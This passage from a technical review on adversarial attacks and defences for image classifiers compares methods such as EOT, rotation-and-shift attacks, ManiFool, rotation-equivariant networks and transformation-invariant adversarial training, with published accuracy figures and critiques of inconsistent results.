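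It is unclear whether adding adversarial training to the defence helps. The paper's abstract reports a large gain, but its introduction calls the combination ineffective and says it lagged behind ordinary adversarial training even on CIFAR-10, where it looked more promising. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) describes BaRT as one of the few defences that still resist tailored attacks, and cites an accuracy of 29 per cent on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had already achieved 45.8 per cent in 2017, though under a different attack.

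### Detecting disagreement

In the three-position example, a detector that compares the model's labels for moved copies of the input would catch the perturbation computed for the centre, because the model is wrong in the centre and right on both sides. It would miss the perturbation computed for all three positions, because the labels agree. EOT with a chosen target label makes the labels agree by pushing every moved copy towards the same wrong answer.

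Earlier results suggest that labels can change more often on ordinary pictures than on adversarial ones. In the original tests of EOT, models gave randomly moved adversarial pictures the attacker's label more often than they gave randomly moved unaltered pictures the correct label. A detector using the same movements might therefore reject ordinary pictures more often than adversarial ones. The comparison is rough, because the detector wouldn't reject an ordinary picture if the model made the same mistake on every copy.

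False alarms are a problem even with small movements. Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift changed the label of at least 5 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Suppose a detector checks five moved copies of each picture and rejects the picture if any copy gets a different label. If each copy had an independent 5 per cent chance of a different label, the detector would reject 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent, of ordinary pictures. The real figure would be lower because the same few pictures tend to change repeatedly. A developer can also reduce false alarms by allowing one disagreement in five, but that makes the detector easier to evade.

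Detectors can also seem more effective than they are when tested on adversarial pictures that the model only barely misclassifies. Athalye and colleagues examined a different type of detector, which measures how far a picture lies from its neighbours. It failed to detect adversarial pictures that the model misclassified with high confidence, even though the attacker had computed them without taking the detector into account.

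### Rotation and shift as attacks

An attacker can also use movement to cause errors, without perturbing any pixels. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10 per cent of the picture's width. Their grid search tried 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations per picture, and counted the picture as misread if any of them caused an error:

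| Search | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random movement | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random movements | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The table shows the accuracy of networks with standard training. A single random movement lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by more than 12 points, so a defence that moves its inputs at random within this range would lose that much accuracy too. Engstrom and colleagues also placed the pictures on a larger black background so that nothing left the frame. Grid search then reduced ImageNet accuracy even further, to 15.4 per cent, which shows that the errors don't come from content lost at the borders.

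Using gradients to search for a rotation and shift was hardly better than picking one at random on ImageNet and slightly worse on CIFAR-10, although gradients work well for pixels. The search has only three numbers to adjust: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. As they change, the loss rises and falls many times, and the search stops at the nearest small peak. For example, a model might misclassify a picture rotated by 5 or 12 degrees but classify it correctly at 8. With 150,528 pixel values, an attack can usually still find a direction that raises the loss. Grid search is practical for three numbers, though not for that many pixel values, and it needs only the model's outputs.

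Engstrom and colleagues tried two remedies. During training, they moved each picture in ten random ways and trained on the version with the highest loss, which made training about six times as slow. At test time, they classified several randomly moved copies and took the most common label. The ImageNet accuracies, with a single prediction first and the vote second, were:

| Training | No attack | Grid search |
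|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% / 73.2% | 31.4% / 40.2% |
| Random movements added, up to 40° | 66.2% / 71.5% | 33.9% / 47.0% |
| Worst of ten movements, up to 30° | 76.1% / 74.9% | 52.8% / 56.5% |

The headline comparison is between the best combination, which scored 56 per cent, and a network trained with extra random movements, which scored 34 per cent. The standard network scored 31 per cent.

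Voting alone helped only on some data. Under grid search, it raised the standard ImageNet network's accuracy by about 9 points but lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 26.0 to 18.8 per cent. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the standard network's accuracy on unaltered pictures by 12 points. Rotating or shifting the input works better if the model has first learned to handle such changes.

Training against pixel perturbations did not protect networks from rotations and shifts. Under grid search, a network trained this way correctly labelled only 6.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.2 per cent of digits, compared with 26.0 per cent of digits for the standard network. When Engstrom and colleagues combined PGD with rotations and shifts, the total loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses, so a defence against one attack still leaves a model open to the other.

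Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, combined movements with colour changes. Their simplest colour change adjusts the whole picture's brightness and contrast by applying the same 12 numbers to every pixel. They report that the resulting pictures transfer better between models than Carlini and Wagner's pixel perturbations and are harder to defend against by retraining.

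### Finding the smallest movement

ManiFool, by Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, searches for the smallest movement that changes the label. It works like DeepFool with an extra restriction:

1. Compute the input gradient of the gap between the current label's score and a rival's.
2. Keep only the part of the gradient that a small rotation, shift or zoom could produce.
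3. Move the picture slightly in that direction and repeat until the label changes.
4. Do the same for other likely rivals and keep the smallest movement.

On images of digits, the method found transformations 1 to 9 per cent larger than those from a near-exhaustive search. For rotation, shift and zoom combined, it took 3.1 seconds per image, compared with 29.5 for the search.

ManiFool's close match with exhaustive search seems to contradict Engstrom and colleagues, who found gradients a poor guide. But ManiFool tries several rival classes, adjusts its step size and uses momentum, which all help it get past small peaks. The match has also been shown only on digits, and Engstrom and colleagues point out that nobody knows how close the method comes to the smallest movement that fools the model on harder images.

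Kanbak and colleagues used ManiFool to compare ImageNet networks and found that, within a family of networks, deeper ones tolerated larger movements. They also retrained a CIFAR-10 network on the pictures ManiFool had produced. After one pass through the data, the average movement needed to fool it rose from 1.13 to 1.78 on their scale. Retraining on random movements of similar size raised it to 1.55, and another pass through the original pictures left it at 1.10. The full retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 0.6 points.

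### Networks built for rotation

Developers can also build tolerance to rotation into the network, for example by applying each filter in four orientations. Dumont and colleagues tested such networks with rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. On CIFAR-10, the share of rotations that caused an error fell from 77.9 to 52.1 per cent. In the ImageNet test, which used a different network design, it fell from 6.5 to 5.4 per cent, but errors from shifts rose from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent.

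Dumont and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures look doubtful. Shifts alone caused errors in 88.8 per cent of cases on their ordinary network, while Engstrom and colleagues' standard network labelled 88.5 per cent of pictures correctly after random shifts of the same size. Dumont and colleagues also report that their ordinary network almost always recognised birds after a movement. A network that labelled nearly every moved picture a bird would produce both results, because it would be wrong on the other nine of the ten classes. The experiment may therefore have measured a fault in the handling of moved pictures as well as the networks' sensitivity to rotation.

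### Training on attacks that survive movement

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, combined fixed movements of the image with adversarial training. Their classifier runs eight or nine crops of an image through the same network and averages the outputs. During training, PGD searches for a single perturbation that raises the total loss over all the crops, and the weights are then adjusted to lower that loss. Because the crops are always the same, the defence has no randomness that could mislead a gradient-based attacker.

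The accuracies under PGD were:

| Data | Ordinary adversarial training | Training over all crops |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.7% | 54.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 92.75% | 93.85% |

The gains are 2.5, 4.7 and 1.1 points, although the paper's abstract gives 3.7 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly on all three datasets.

In a further test on digits, Yao and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each crop during training but still averaged over crops at test time. Accuracy under attack was 93.4 per cent, almost the same as with ordinary adversarial training. This indicates that averaging over crops adds little by itself, and that the gain comes from training against perturbations that each work on all the crops. They suggest that separate perturbations pull the weights in conflicting directions.

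The defence also passed some of the checks for misleading gradients. Perturbations transferred from other models did less damage than direct attacks, and the new model was still more robust than the old one against an attack that estimates gradients from the outputs. But the evaluation predates AutoAttack, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 50.3 per cent when PGD ran for 20 steps instead of seven. The gains are also small compared with later progress in adversarial training.

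### Perturbations that protect pictures

Some people perturb their own pictures to stop a face-recognition system from identifying them, or to stop an image generator from learning to imitate their work. In these cases the person who adds the perturbation is the defender, and anyone who resizes, crops or re-encodes the picture may remove the protection.

An adaptive attacker studies a model's defence before computing the perturbation, but someone who protects a photograph has to publish it before knowing what a copier will do to it, which gives the copier an advantage. EOT can be used to design the perturbation to withstand likely changes, such as a moderate crop, but the copier can choose an unlikely one, or try several and keep whichever works. If a perturbation had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of five independent treatments, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one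 would remove it (1 − 0.9⁵).

Tests with unaware attackers are more relevant to this use, and in those tests enlarging a picture by one pixel undid nearly all the DeepFool perturbations. But that experiment attacked classifiers with perturbations that were nearly as small as possible. A protective perturbation can be larger, and it has to disturb a face-recognition system's features or a generator's training rather than a single label, so resizing may not have the same effect on it.
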